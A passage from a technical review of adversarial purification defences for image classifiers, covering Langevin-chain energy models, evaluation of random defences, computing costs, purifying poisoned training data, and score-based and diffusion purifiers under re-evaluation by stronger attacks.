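Their own evaluation first checks the clean image with 150 chains, then checks each attacked version in two stages. At each step of the attack, the 15 chains used to compute the gradient also produce a label. If that label is wrong, the evaluator runs 150 new chains on the same attacked image and counts the attack as successful only if they also produce a wrong label. Using 150 chains at every step would take ten times as much computation.

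To see what the second stage adds, suppose that an attack has no effect and that a two-class vote decides each check. An attack with 50 steps has 51 checks, including one after the last step. The table gives the chance that at least one check wrongly records a successful attack.

| Chance that one chain is right | 1 chain per check | 15 chains per check | 15 chains, then 150 to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
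| 99% | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7% |

The confirmation nearly eliminates the problem except on borderline images. For an image classified correctly 60% of the time with one chain, the chance of a false success rises from 7% to nearly 30% if a success in any of five restarts counts. False successes make the defence look weaker than it is, so they can't explain why the 54.9% robust accuracy from 2021 was too high.

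Du and colleagues tested each saved image once, which leaves far less room for chance errors than 51 tests along the way. That may be why 50 chains were enough for them when Hill and colleagues needed 150. Du and colleagues also re-tested saved images from DiffAttack, a published attack on diffusion-based purifiers. The original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 46.9% for one such purifier. Re-testing with 50 purified copies per image gave 61.6%, although the test images were not the same.

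Robust accuracy can vary widely between runs of the same attack. In another test, Du and colleagues ran an attack on a diffusion-based purifier three times with the same 60 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% when they classified each attacked image from one purified copy, and from 55.0% to 58.3% when they used 50 copies.

Chance errors can also make an attack look too weak. AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, keeps one attacked version of each image for the final test. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), its code accepted a version as successful after one wrong label, even against random defences. It could therefore keep a version that had fooled the classifier once by luck and discard one that fooled it most of the time. The paper proposes testing each candidate 20 times and keeping the one that the classifier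 labels correctly least often.

Lee and Kim ran the attack for 200 steps, averaging over 20 purified copies, and reported the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

### Attackers who try again

An evaluator who wants to know whether F(x) is right should exclude chance errors, but someone running the defence as a service can't always ignore them, because an attacker may be able to submit the same picture many times and need only one wrong label.

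Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, analysed repeated attacks on random classifiers. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it is right on all N independent attempts with probability p^N. At p = 99%, an attacker who submits the image 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers always gives an image the same label, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker.

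They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the random version became less robust than the fixed version as the number of attempts grew.

In the same experiments, PGD did about equally well against the random and fixed versions of smoothing once each vote used about five copies, even though an attacker who knows the fixed random numbers has to fool only those particular copies. JEM's defence also had nearly the same robustness in both versions, with one, two or five chains. Lucas and colleagues conclude that these defences get their protection from the processing and averaging, not from unpredictability. They recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also evaluate a fixed version.

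A 1,500-step defence with fixed noise would use the same 150 noise sequences for every picture. Nobody has published a test of this for the 2021 model.

The risk from repeated attempts is greatest when the defence uses a single purified copy, as many diffusion-based purifiers do. When Wang and colleagues evaluated each input ten times and counted any wrong label as a failure, robust accuracy fell below 30% for the defences they tested. According to *DiffBreak* (2024), classifying from one purified copy is statistically invalid, and a majority vote over several copies gives a partial but meaningful gain in robustness. The paper also describes an attack that defeats the vote, as expected from the variance and bias argument when an attacker can shift most copies at once.

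### The cost of one prediction

Hill and colleagues ran 1,500 Langevin steps on a batch of 100 images in about 13 seconds on an RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card. That is about 0.13 seconds of the card's time per chain in a full batch.

| Task for one image | Chains | Gradient steps | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 1 | 1,500 | 0.13 s |
| Averaged prediction, H = 150 | 150 | 225,000 | 19.5 s |
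| One step of the BPDA+EOT attack | 15 | 22,500 | 1.95 s |
| One complete attack, 51 checks | 765 | 1.15 million | 99 s |

One PGD step on the bare classifier, which requires a forward and a backward pass, takes about as long as 30 Langevin steps. Classifying an image without the defence requires only the forward pass, so an averaged prediction takes at least 7,500 times as long as an undefended one.

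Adding chains increases the total computation but not necessarily the waiting time, because the chains are independent and can run on several cards at once. Adding steps increases both, since each step needs the result of the one before. With 150 chains, two cards could classify an image in about 13 seconds. Doubling the number of steps, K, would double that time.

The same figures explain why the main evaluation reportedly took 2.5 days for the 10,000 test images on four cards. The first check of every clean image with 150 chains takes 2.3 days on one card, and a complete attack on the roughly 5,500 images that survive takes another 6.3. Split across four cards, this work takes about 2.1 days. Partial attacks on the images that failed, and the 150-chain confirmations, could account for most of the rest.

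This fits one run of the attack, without restarts. Five full attacks on each surviving image would occupy the four cards for at least eight days, so the 2.5 days are probably the time for one of the five restarts.

The energy network was small, with fewer than 700,000 weights. Langevin steps with Du and Mordatch's network or with JEM took about 20 to 30 times as long. At that speed, an averaged prediction would take 6.5 to 10 minutes per image on one card, and the 2.5-day evaluation would take 50 to 75 days. Hill and colleagues gave this computing time as one of their reasons for not running BPDA+EOT against either model.

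The computation required also limited later work. Crum and colleagues ran their adaptive attack at only one strength because it needs so much computation. Yoon and colleagues, whose purifier takes far fewer steps, average over only ten runs.

A defender could save computation by adding chains only when they are needed. For instance, it could run 15 chains, accept the label if one class is well ahead, and otherwise continue to 150. If four images in five were clear after 15 chains, the average would be 42 chains per image, or about 5.5 seconds. The top two classes of Hill and colleagues' stable image were far apart with only five chains, which suggests that some images would be clear early, but they did not report how many. An attacker could make the defender run more chains by submitting borderline images.

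### Who pays more

Hill and colleagues note that an attacker's 50 PGD steps on the bare classifier take about as long as 1,500 Langevin steps, and conclude that their model can defend images about as fast as such an attacker can produce them. But this comparison is for a single chain. With H = 150 chains, the defender uses about 150 times as much compute per image as an attacker who ignores the purifier.

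An adaptive attacker needs more computation per image than the defender. One complete BPDA+EOT attack uses 765 chains, about five times as many as an averaged prediction, and five restarts use about 25 times as many. The exact-gradient attack takes even more computation. Du and colleagues needed 13 minutes per image to run it and 27 seconds to reclassify a saved image with 50 chains, a ratio of about 29.

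The defender can still do most of the total computation, because it has to purify every picture, while an attacker chooses which pictures to attack. A service that classified a million small pictures a day would need about 226 RTX 2070 Super cards to average over 150 chains. If attackers used BPDA+EOT on one picture in a thousand, together they would need a little more than one card. Faster cards would reduce both numbers by the same factor.

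Hill and colleagues mention that the computation their defence requires is an obstacle for attackers, but they also state, citing Athalye and colleagues, that robustness does not depend on anyone's computing resources. Whether a perturbation that fools F exists does not depend on how much computation it takes to find, and an attacker may find a more efficient search. In 2021, the memory needed for exact gradients through 1,500 steps was an obstacle to attackers. Du and colleagues later ran their exact-gradient attack on graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory, and an experiment on 510 images took four and a half days.

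## Training a model for a chosen chain length

The 2021 energy models stay stable for far more steps than the defence uses. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues instead train a model whose chains stay realistic for a chosen number of steps, K_def, and allow longer chains to become unrealistic.

The 2021 recipe keeps a bank of stored images and continues their chains throughout training without restarting them. Stored images can get stuck in one part of image space and carry the same defects for many updates. A bank of 10,000 or 20,000 images also can't represent the variety of ImageNet. The 2022 paper has a separate recipe for very long chains, which Hill and colleagues applied to ImageNet only at 64 by 64 pixels, though their defensive model works at 224 by 224.

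### Replacing stored images at random

The bank holds 20,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. At the start, all of them come from a generator, a separate image-making network that Hill and colleagues take ready-trained and never change. Each training update then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of real photographs and a batch of images from the bank.
2. Run 100 Langevin steps from each bank image under the current energy.
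3. Update the energy network's weights from the two batches in the usual way.
4. Return the samples to the bank, but replace each one, with probability p, by a new image from the generator.

The replacement rate is

p = K / K_def

where K is the number of Langevin steps per update. For K = 100 and K_def = 2,000, p is 0.05. An average sample then lasts 20 updates, or 2,000 steps, before the generator replaces it. Hill and colleagues give this value in their main text. Their list of settings has 0.05 for ImageNet but 0.025 for CIFAR-10, which makes the average lifetime 4,000 steps.

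Chain lifetimes vary widely around the average. The table gives the share of samples in a typical update whose chains have run for at least a given number of steps.

| Steps since replacement | p = 0.05 | p = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 95% | 98% |
| 2,000 or more | 38% | 62% |
| 5,000 or more | 8% | 29% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.6% | 8% |

Training corrects the energy only where samples go, so the correction fades gradually beyond K_def. With p = 0.025, it should reach considerably further.

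JEM also replaced 5% of its samples at each update, but with random noise. A chain that starts from noise takes many steps to resemble a photograph, so each update mixes unfinished images with finished ones, which can destabilise training. Images from a good generator avoid this problem and resemble the images that a purifier starts from. Hill and colleagues found that real photographs work as replacements too. Neither source would be much use for training an energy model to generate pictures, because the starting images are already good.

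### Slowing the weights down

The weights change while a sample's chain is running, so random replacement alone isn't enough. If a batch has 100 images, each of the 20,000 stored images takes part in about one update in 200, so its 20 updates are spread over about 4,000 versions of the model. The result approximates a 2,000-step chain of the current model only if those versions are nearly identical.

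Hill and colleagues lower the learning rate in stages. It starts at 0.0001 and drops by a factor of ten after 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 125,000 updates, so it is 0.00000001 for the last 25,000. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training without lowering the rate, the images did not stay realistic over 1,500 steps.

The 2022 recipe used the Adam optimiser throughout, whereas the 2021 recipe had to switch to SGD. This suggests that Adam was a problem in 2021 because it moved the weights too fast, as Crum and colleagues' account implies. However, the comparison is confounded because the 2022 recipe also replaces samples.

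The same method can produce much longer windows. With a low enough replacement rate, Hill and colleagues got stable chains of at least 50,000 steps, for which the formula gives p = 0.002.

### Outside the trained window

Hill and colleagues computed the FID of 5,000 images as their chains progressed. For the model trained for defence, the FID stayed reasonably low over a range of about 2,000 steps, then rose as the images became defective. For the long-run model, it stayed reasonable throughout.

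A mid-run model adds a second upper limit on K, because the chain has to stay inside the window. With the 2021 model, images were still realistic after 5,000 steps, and the loss of class information set the limit. With a mid-run model, the defender has to estimate the chain length before training and then refine it by a sweep. Lengthening the chain later, for instance in response to a stronger attack, may mean retraining the model. Averaging over more chains doesn't help beyond the window, because the chains all drift towards defective images.

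Some generative models don't allow this control over the window. Hill and colleagues tried purification with a pre-trained score network, which estimates the gradient of the log-probability directly and is trained without running chains. They started the chains from the incoming images and tested 125 of them under BPDA+EOT. The images saturated quickly, and natural accuracy collapsed before any robustness appeared. They note the contrast with Yoon and colleagues, who reported success with a score-based purifier.

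### CIFAR-10 with 2,000 steps

The 2022 defence on CIFAR-10 used an ordinarily trained classifier, as in 2021. Both results in the table are for BPDA+EOT attacks at 8/255 with 50 steps.

| | 2021 model | 2022 model |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin steps | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Chains per prediction | 150 | 128 |
| Chains per attack step | 15 | 48 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Natural accuracy | 84.1% | 79% |
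| Robust accuracy | 54.9% | 56.7% |

The settings in the last column come from the list in the paper's appendix.

Hill and colleagues present this as an improvement in robustness from a more reliable training method, but the gain is 1.8 points, barely more than the sampling error of about ±1.7 points on the difference. The 2022 attack averaged over more chains, which makes the gain more impressive, but the 2021 evaluation restarted each attack five times, while the 2022 paper describes a single start. The new model's natural accuracy is also five points lower, and some of that loss may come from running 500 more steps. On these figures, it classifies more images correctly than the old model only if at least 74% of them are attacked.

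The 2022 figures also rely on BPDA's approximate gradient, which Du and colleagues found, with the smooth model, can greatly overstate robustness. Yuan Du worked on both the 2022 defence and the later attack, and combined them in a 2025 dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification*. In its abstract, Du presents mid-run training as a contribution and then states that exact-gradient attacks expose the limitations of such defences. The 56.7% figure is therefore probably far too high.

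### ImageNet with 200 steps

On ImageNet, Hill and colleagues limited attack perturbations to 2/255, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 limit. They protected a normally trained classifier with 200 Langevin steps and 64 chains per prediction, and attacked 10,000 validation images for 50 steps with 16 chains per step. Natural accuracy was 68.4% and robust accuracy was 41.8%.

Fast and Free adversarial training, which need relatively little computation, had natural accuracies of 60.9% and 64.4% at the same limit, and both had a robust accuracy of 43.4%. Purification looks comparable with these. A newer form of adversarial training did much better, with 82.2% natural and 58.6% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, which is twice as large. Hill and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and acknowledge that the best adversarially trained models perform better.

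They also attacked 1,600 images using 200 attack steps instead of 50 and 32 chains per step instead of 16. Robust accuracy was 38%, which they describe as consistent with the main result. But it is 3.8 points lower, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so the main evaluation probably overstated robustness even against BPDA+EOT.

They chose 200 steps after a sweep over K showed reasonable natural and robust accuracy at that length. Training did not limit them to 200 steps, since the ImageNet model's replacement rate of 0.05 corresponds to 2,000 steps. The choice is surprising because Hill and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they never saw significant benefits from short chains.

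Part of the difference is only apparent, since the larger step size makes 200 steps on ImageNet equivalent to about 800 on CIFAR-10.

The smaller perturbation may not be enough to explain the rest. An ImageNet picture at this size has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. If the values were independent, as in the one-well example, shrinking the shift per value by a factor of four would divide the KL divergence by 16, while the extra values would multiply it by 49. The KL divergence would be about three times as large, so the attack would be easier to detect and take longer to erase. This calculation exaggerates the effect of image size because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are strongly related, but an attack limited to 2/255 isn't necessarily weak on a large image.

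One reason to stop early is to preserve class information. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories differ only in detail, and a chain is likely to blur those together first. Another reason is to limit computation. A full 50-step attack with 16 chains takes 160,000 gradient evaluations per image at 200 Langevin steps, and would take 1.6 million at 2,000, each on an image 49 times as large. Hill and colleagues say that using the heavier attack's resources for every evaluation would be infeasible even at 200 steps. Their results don't separate these two reasons. A sweep on clean images at several step sizes would at least show how soon class information fades.

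### Cleaning poisoned training data

Langevin chains can also protect a classifier from data poisoning if they are applied before training. A poisoning attacker adds slightly altered pictures to the training set, and the classifier learns a hidden fault from them. The altered pictures look normal and carry correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably miss them. In an attack called Narcissus, the altered pictures share a faint pattern, the trigger, and the trained classifier assigns any picture with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Another attack, Gradient Matching, needs no trigger and makes the classifier mislabel one particular test image.

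In *PureEBM*, Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024) couldn't know which training images were poisoned, so they ran one Langevin chain from each image and trained a classifier on the results in the ordinary way. They did not purify test images. Most of their chains in this setting had 150 steps, a length they call mid-run but Hill and colleagues would call short-run.

They justify the choice by noting that after about 150 to 200 steps, a purified poisoned image is closer to its clean original than to the poisoned version the chain started from. If the chain's random changes are unrelated to the perturbation, this happens once half of the perturbation is gone. In the one-well example with width 0.1, that takes 138 steps. The width was arbitrary, so the match with their figure is a coincidence. The calculation does show that this criterion is much weaker than the one for defending a finished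 classifier. A 1,500-step chain in the same well leaves 0.05% of the perturbation.

They also varied the number of steps while training a small, very fast network on CIFAR-10, with Narcissus poison in 1% of the images. Poison success is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class.

| Langevin steps | Poison success | Natural accuracy | Purification and training time |
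|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 94.0% | 7 s |
| 25 | 10.6% | 92.8% | 55 s |
| 50 | 2.2% | 92.4% | 93 s |
| 150 | 1.9% | 91.5% | 245 s |
| 300 | 1.7% | 90.6% | 478 s |

The differences in poison success between 50 and 300 steps are smaller than the variation between triggers, which is around one point. Natural accuracy falls steadily, by 1.8 points over the same range. For this network, 50 steps would have been a better choice than 150.

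Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, in *PureGen* (2024), extended the method to more datasets and compared it with a diffusion model. They trained their purifiers on pictures that didn't overlap with the poisoned set. The Langevin chains have 150 steps. Each entry below gives poison success, then natural accuracy. For Gradient Matching, poison success is the share of trained classifiers that mislabel the chosen image. CINIC-10 mixes CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet pictures, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

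| Training set and poison | No defence | Langevin chain | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching | 44% / 94.8% | 1% / 93.0% | 0% / 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 44.0% / 94.9% | 1.4% / 92.9% | 1.8% / 92.9% |
| CINIC-10, Narcissus | 62.1% / 86.3% | 7.7% / 82.4% | 18.9% / 81.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching | 26% / 65.2% | 2% / 63.3% | 10% / 60.0% |

The chain lowers accuracy by two to four points, while the 2021 defence lowers it by eleven at prediction. Saving the pictures as JPEG files works as well as the chain against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, which suggests that these poisons are fragile. The chain's advantage is clearer on the other two datasets.

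Purifiers that Bhat and colleagues trained on flowers or faces still stopped the CIFAR-10 poisons, with only a slight loss of natural accuracy. A chain this short apparently relies more on general features of photographs than on separate regions for classes such as frogs and trucks.

### One chain per image

A chain that ends in the wrong class does less harm in training than at prediction. At prediction it can cause a wrong answer, but in training it spoils only one of 50,000 images. Pooladzandi and colleagues justify using a single chain by saying that its result varies little. That wouldn't hold at 1,500 steps, where averaging over chains raised the smooth model's natural accuracy considerably, but in training the classifier learns from thousands of chains anyway.

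The classifier also adapts to purified images during training, so it is less likely to misclassify them. Since the test images aren't purified, they lose no class information. The remaining loss in accuracy presumably comes from training on slightly altered images and testing on unaltered ones.

Purifying the CIFAR-10 training set once takes 50,000 chains of 150 steps, or 7.5 million gradient steps, about as many as 33 averaged predictions with the 2021 defence. Bhat and colleagues measured 923 seconds for this purification on a TPU, a type of AI processor, compared with 3,690 seconds for training one classifier. Further classifiers can train on the same purified images, and predictions take no longer than without a defence.

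However, the classifier also averages over the training set as it learns, which helps the attacker. Every Narcissus picture carries the same trigger, so the traces that survive purification add up while the random noise cancels. With ten times as many poisoned pictures, the evidence for the trigger is ten times as strong. In wells of width 0.1, offsetting that would take about 360 steps instead of 150.

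Bhat and colleagues saw the defence fail in this way when Narcissus poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. After Langevin purification, the attack's average success was 52.5%, and almost 100% for the worst trigger. Ten percent is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class contains, and Narcissus alters images of the class it targets, so the classifier probably had no clean examples of that class to learn from. The diffusion purifier, with 75 steps in the standard setting, held average success to 6.4%, and alternating the two purifiers several times reduced it to 3.8%. But diffusion took 4,181 seconds on the standard task and lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by almost 15 points. When the perturbation limit was also doubled to 16/255, every version failed on most triggered images.

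An attacker who poisons data has to prepare the pictures before the defender draws the noise, so the attacker can't adjust them to it. Bhat and colleagues tried to craft Narcissus triggers that survive purification by computing gradients through the Langevin chain, and found almost no loss of protection. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they were attacking their own defence, and similar tests of prediction-time purifiers turned out to be too weak.

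Removing poisons of this strength may not require a long chain. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a purifier that rebuilds each picture from a fixed set of learned patterns in a single network pass. The paper reports poison success between 0 and 1.64%, with 91 to 95% accuracy on clean images.

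## Replacing the long chain with one dose of noise

A Langevin chain spreads its noise over 1,500 small steps. Yoon and colleagues add all the noise before the first step, then clean up the picture in a few steps without adding more. The standard deviation of this noise, σ, plays the role of the chain length K. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in the picture, while too much hides the object.

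### Learning to denoise

Yoon and colleagues use a score network as their purifier. Its output, the score, plays the role that -∇U plays in an energy-based model. They train the network by denoising score matching, which means adding Gaussian noise to a photograph and adjusting the network until its output points from the noisy picture back towards the photograph. On CIFAR-10 they use 232 noise levels, with standard deviations between 0.008 and 50.

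Training makes the network reliable near photographs with added noise but doesn't correct it in places that only a long chain would reach. This may be why Hill and colleagues saw images saturate when they ran long chains with a score network.

To purify a picture x', Yoon and colleagues compute

x_0 = x' + σε

x_t = x_{t-1} + α_{t-1} s(x_{t-1})

where ε is standard normal noise and s is the score. They recalculate the step size α at every step, aiming to shrink the score by 5% each time, and stop early if it nearly vanishes. They leave out the fresh noise of a Langevin step because accuracy rose much faster without it, but this gives up the guarantee that the chain approaches a steady state. The final prediction averages the classifier's output over 10 runs, each with its own dose.

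Yoon and colleagues give no step count for their main results. Lee and Kim, who re-evaluated the defence, say it used up to eight steps.

### The size of the dose

The main experiments use σ = 0.25, which comes from a rule of thumb that divides the median distance between two pictures in the dataset by the square root of the number of values in a picture. Yoon and colleagues also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at other doses. Both attacks in the table have a limit of 8/255.

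| σ | Natural accuracy | PGD on the bare classifier | BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.20 | 86.8% | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.30 | 81.0% | 78.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

The best dose is about 0.1 against an attacker who ignores the purifier and about 0.25 against BPDA+EOT. Beyond 0.25, natural accuracy falls by almost nine points while robust accuracy stays level, as it did in the long-chain sweep beyond about 2,000 steps.

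The third column doesn't match the paper's main comparison, which gives 85.5% at σ = 0.1 and 80.2% at σ = 0.25 for the same kind of attack, although the natural accuracies are identical. Yoon and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The same dose of noise lowers accuracy more when the classes are finer. At σ = 0.25, natural accuracy fell from the bare classifier's 95.8% to 86.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 79.9% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100, about twice the loss. This is better evidence than the long-chain results on CIFAR-100, which don't include the bare classifier's accuracy.

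Most of the protection at 8/255 must come from the denoising steps, though Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the noise, which they say "screens out" the perturbation. The noise in each value is about eight times the attacker's limit, but the attacker's 3,072 small changes add up along one chosen direction. Along that direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attack can move the picture by 1.74, or seven standard deviations. An observer who knew both the clean and the attacked picture could therefore almost always tell which one had received the noise.

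### What stronger attacks did to the 70%

One of two original experiments that suggested BPDA was too weak used SPSA, an attack that computes no gradients and instead queries the whole defence with randomly altered pictures. Without a dose of noise (σ = 0), accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but 47.6% under SPSA. A gradient attack that does worse than one that uses no gradients is probably following a misleading gradient. At σ = 0.25 the order reversed, with accuracy of 70.0% under BPDA+EOT and 80.8% under SPSA, so the comparison no longer suggested that the gradient attack was weak.

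The second experiment varied how many noisy copies the attacker averaged over. Robust accuracy fell from 70.0% with 15 copies, the standard setting, to 67.6% with 50, so the attack was still improving.

The purifier is short enough for an attacker to compute its gradient directly. Lee and Kim did this and cut its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 33.5%, about half the published figure. They tested 512 images and measured a natural accuracy of 85.7%, which matches the σ = 0.25 setting. They didn't repeat the sweep over σ, so the BPDA+EOT figures above are still only upper estimates, and the best dose against the stronger attack is unknown.

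### A different dose for each picture

A fixed dose of noise harms accuracy on some pictures more than others. Yoon and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10 photographs with common defects such as fog and reduced contrast. With σ = 0.25, the defence lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.9% to 63.0% on foggy pictures and from 75.2% to 48.0% on low-contrast ones. The noise is equally strong everywhere, so it hides faint outlines first.

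They therefore tried choosing the dose for each picture. Attacked pictures usually have a longer score vector than clean ones, so the purifier measures the vector's length and applies σ = 0.25 if it exceeds a threshold and σ = 0.05 otherwise. Natural accuracy rose from 86.1% to 95.7%, almost as high as without purification, and robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT at 8/255 was 69.9%. Accuracy on foggy pictures recovered to 76.5%.

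An attacker can target the threshold. Yoon and colleagues built an attack that misleads the classifier while reducing the score's length, and their length test separated the attacked pictures from clean ones less well. An attacked picture that falls below the threshold gets the light dose, at which robust accuracy was only 6.1%. They report results for the combined defence only under BPDA+EOT, so the ten-point gain in natural accuracy may come with a large, unmeasured loss of robustness.

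### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the score network with a diffusion model and called the defence DiffPure. A diffusion model learns to undo a process that turns photographs into pure noise as a time t runs from 0 to 1. The defender runs this process on the incoming picture x_a only as far as a small time t*:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 - α(t*)) · ε

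The number α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the picture fades while the noise strengthens. The defender then runs the learned process backwards from t* to 0. At each step, the network estimates the score for pictures at that step's noise level, and the update removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.

With the usual noise schedule and pixel values rescaled to run from -1 to 1, as is common for these models, t* values of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 correspond to σ = 0.17, 0.26 and 0.36 on the 0-to-1 scale. Nie and colleagues reverse the noising in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. That took 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics card, compared with 0.055 seconds without the defence, and the time grows in proportion to t*.

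The KL divergence between noised clean images and noised attacked images provably never rises as t increases. The two populations draw together, so a defender can choose a t* that brings them as close as desired. But the theorem applies to whole populations, and a defender has only one image. For a single image and its attacked version, with a perturbation of 8/255, the KL divergence is still about 52 at t* = 0.1.

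The theorem also does not ensure that the restored picture keeps its class. A second theorem by Nie and colleagues limits how far the restored picture can be from the clean one, but the bound is too loose to help. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 95% confidence, two of its three terms already add up to 15.5. Two different CIFAR-10 pictures are typically about 13.9 apart, by the rule that gave Yoon and colleagues σ = 0.25, so the bound allows the restored picture to be an unrelated photograph.

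### One dose in the two-well example

The two-well example shows how one dose of noise differs from a long chain. Suppose the reverse process is perfect, meaning it picks each clean picture with its probability given the noisy one. In a single well of width s, a dose σ then leaves a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of the attacker's shift.

The table's second and third columns use 3,072 independent values in wells of width 0.1, under an attack of size 8/255. The last column uses two wells of the same width with bottoms 1.26 apart, as before.

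| Purification | Shift left | Largest possible difference in label shares (points) | Pictures that end in the wrong well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose, σ = 0.1 | 50% | 100 | under 0.1% |
| One dose, σ = 0.25 | 14% | 77 | 1.4% |
| One dose, σ = 0.5 | 4% | 26 | 16% |
| One dose, σ = 1 | 1% | 7 | 35% |
| Three rounds, σ = 0.25 each | 0.3% | 2 | 4% |
| 1,500 Langevin steps | 0.05% | 0.4 | 1% |

The two requirements for the long chain also apply to a single dose of noise, and in this example no dose meets both. Doubling a large dose only cuts the remaining shift to a quarter, while the chain shrinks it exponentially with K. The dose also blurs the class and the perturbation at the same time, so it doesn't benefit from the long time a chain takes to cross the ridge.

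The result depends heavily on the distance between classes. If the bottoms of the wells were twice as far apart, a noise dose of 0.5 would send about 1% of pictures to the wrong well instead of 16%. Real classes may well be that far apart, since they differ in many values at once.

Repeated rounds of noising and denoising connect the single dose of noise to the long chain. A perfect round leaves the model's distribution of pictures unchanged, so a long series of rounds is a chain that loses information about its starting picture and settles into that distribution. Three rounds at σ = 0.25 remove more of the shift than one dose at σ = 1, and far fewer pictures lose their class.

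Purification with a single dose of noise does not run toward a steady state, because the noise schedule fixes where the process stops. The defender can also take fewer, larger reverse steps without changing the dose, whereas in a Langevin chain the step count sets both the amount of noise and the computing time. However, Lee and Kim found that taking more reverse steps at the same dose can improve robustness.

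### The sweep over t*

Nie and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. As t* grew, natural accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose to a peak at a small t* and then fell.

The peak depended on the attack. It was at 0.075 and 0.1 for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and at 0.15 for an attack that slightly warps the picture instead of changing its brightness values. The paper's text and tables disagree about which of the first two values goes with which attack. The tables assign 0.1 to ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and 0.075 to ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, which fits the paper's explanation that the smaller perturbation needs less noise.

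At t* = 0.1, natural accuracy was 89.0% and robust accuracy was 70.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Lowering t* to 0.075 raised natural accuracy to 91.0% but cut robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT at the same limit from 81.4% to 77.4%. A defender has to choose t* without knowing which attack will come. Drawing t* at random from a narrow range around 0.1 didn't clearly help, since robust accuracy rose only from 70.6% to 72.1% and the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points.

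Larger photographs with simpler labels tolerate far more noise. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.4 and 0.5 on pictures of faces. Natural accuracy at detecting eyeglasses was almost the same at both settings, 93.9% and 93.8%, while accuracy at detecting smiles fell from 89.8% to 87.6%. Glasses cover a large area, and noise in neighbouring pixels averages out over it.

### Langevin steps with the same diffusion model

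In one experiment, Nie and colleagues compared the single dose of noise with plain Langevin sampling, using the same network for both. The Langevin chain started from the attacked picture and used the network's score at t = 0, which describes clean pictures, as its fixed gradient. An optional force pulled the chain back towards the attacked picture.

The search covered 96 combinations of the pull toward the attacked picture, the step scale and the noise strength. The best combination had almost no pull, so holding the chain near the attacked picture didn't help. The table also includes a version that reverses the diffusion without fresh noise. All figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

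| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin steps, score at t = 0 | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Dose, reverse process without noise | 90.8% | 39.9% |
| Dose, reverse process with noise | 89.0% | 70.6% |

Nie and colleagues suggest that the Langevin version fails because the score at t = 0 is unreliable for perturbed images, whereas the reverse process uses a score suited to each noise level.

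The result is weak evidence about the 2021 defence. Under the same assumption about pixel values, the best Langevin setting adds as much total noise as about 250 steps of size 0.01, one sixth the length of the 2021 chain. The search included settings equivalent to 2,500 and 25,000 steps, and these did worse. But a network not trained with chains may have no realistic steady state, so long chains were likely to fail in this experiment.

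### The re-evaluation by Lee and Kim

Computing the gradient directly through DiffPure's 100 reverse steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving an additional equation, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead based their attack on a shortened copy of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and computed the gradient directly through that copy. The defence itself still ran all 100 steps.

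| Gradient used by the attacker | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Copy with 4 reverse steps | 62.9% |
| Copy with 10 reverse steps | 50.1% |
| Copy with 20 reverse steps | 46.8% |

The attack in every row is PGD+EOT at 8/255. Robust accuracy fell each time the copy came closer to the real purifier, so 46.8% is probably still too high. The same approach narrowed the gap between the noisy and noiseless reverse processes from 31 points in the original test to about 11. The noiseless version was still lower, at 36.0% under a direct gradient.

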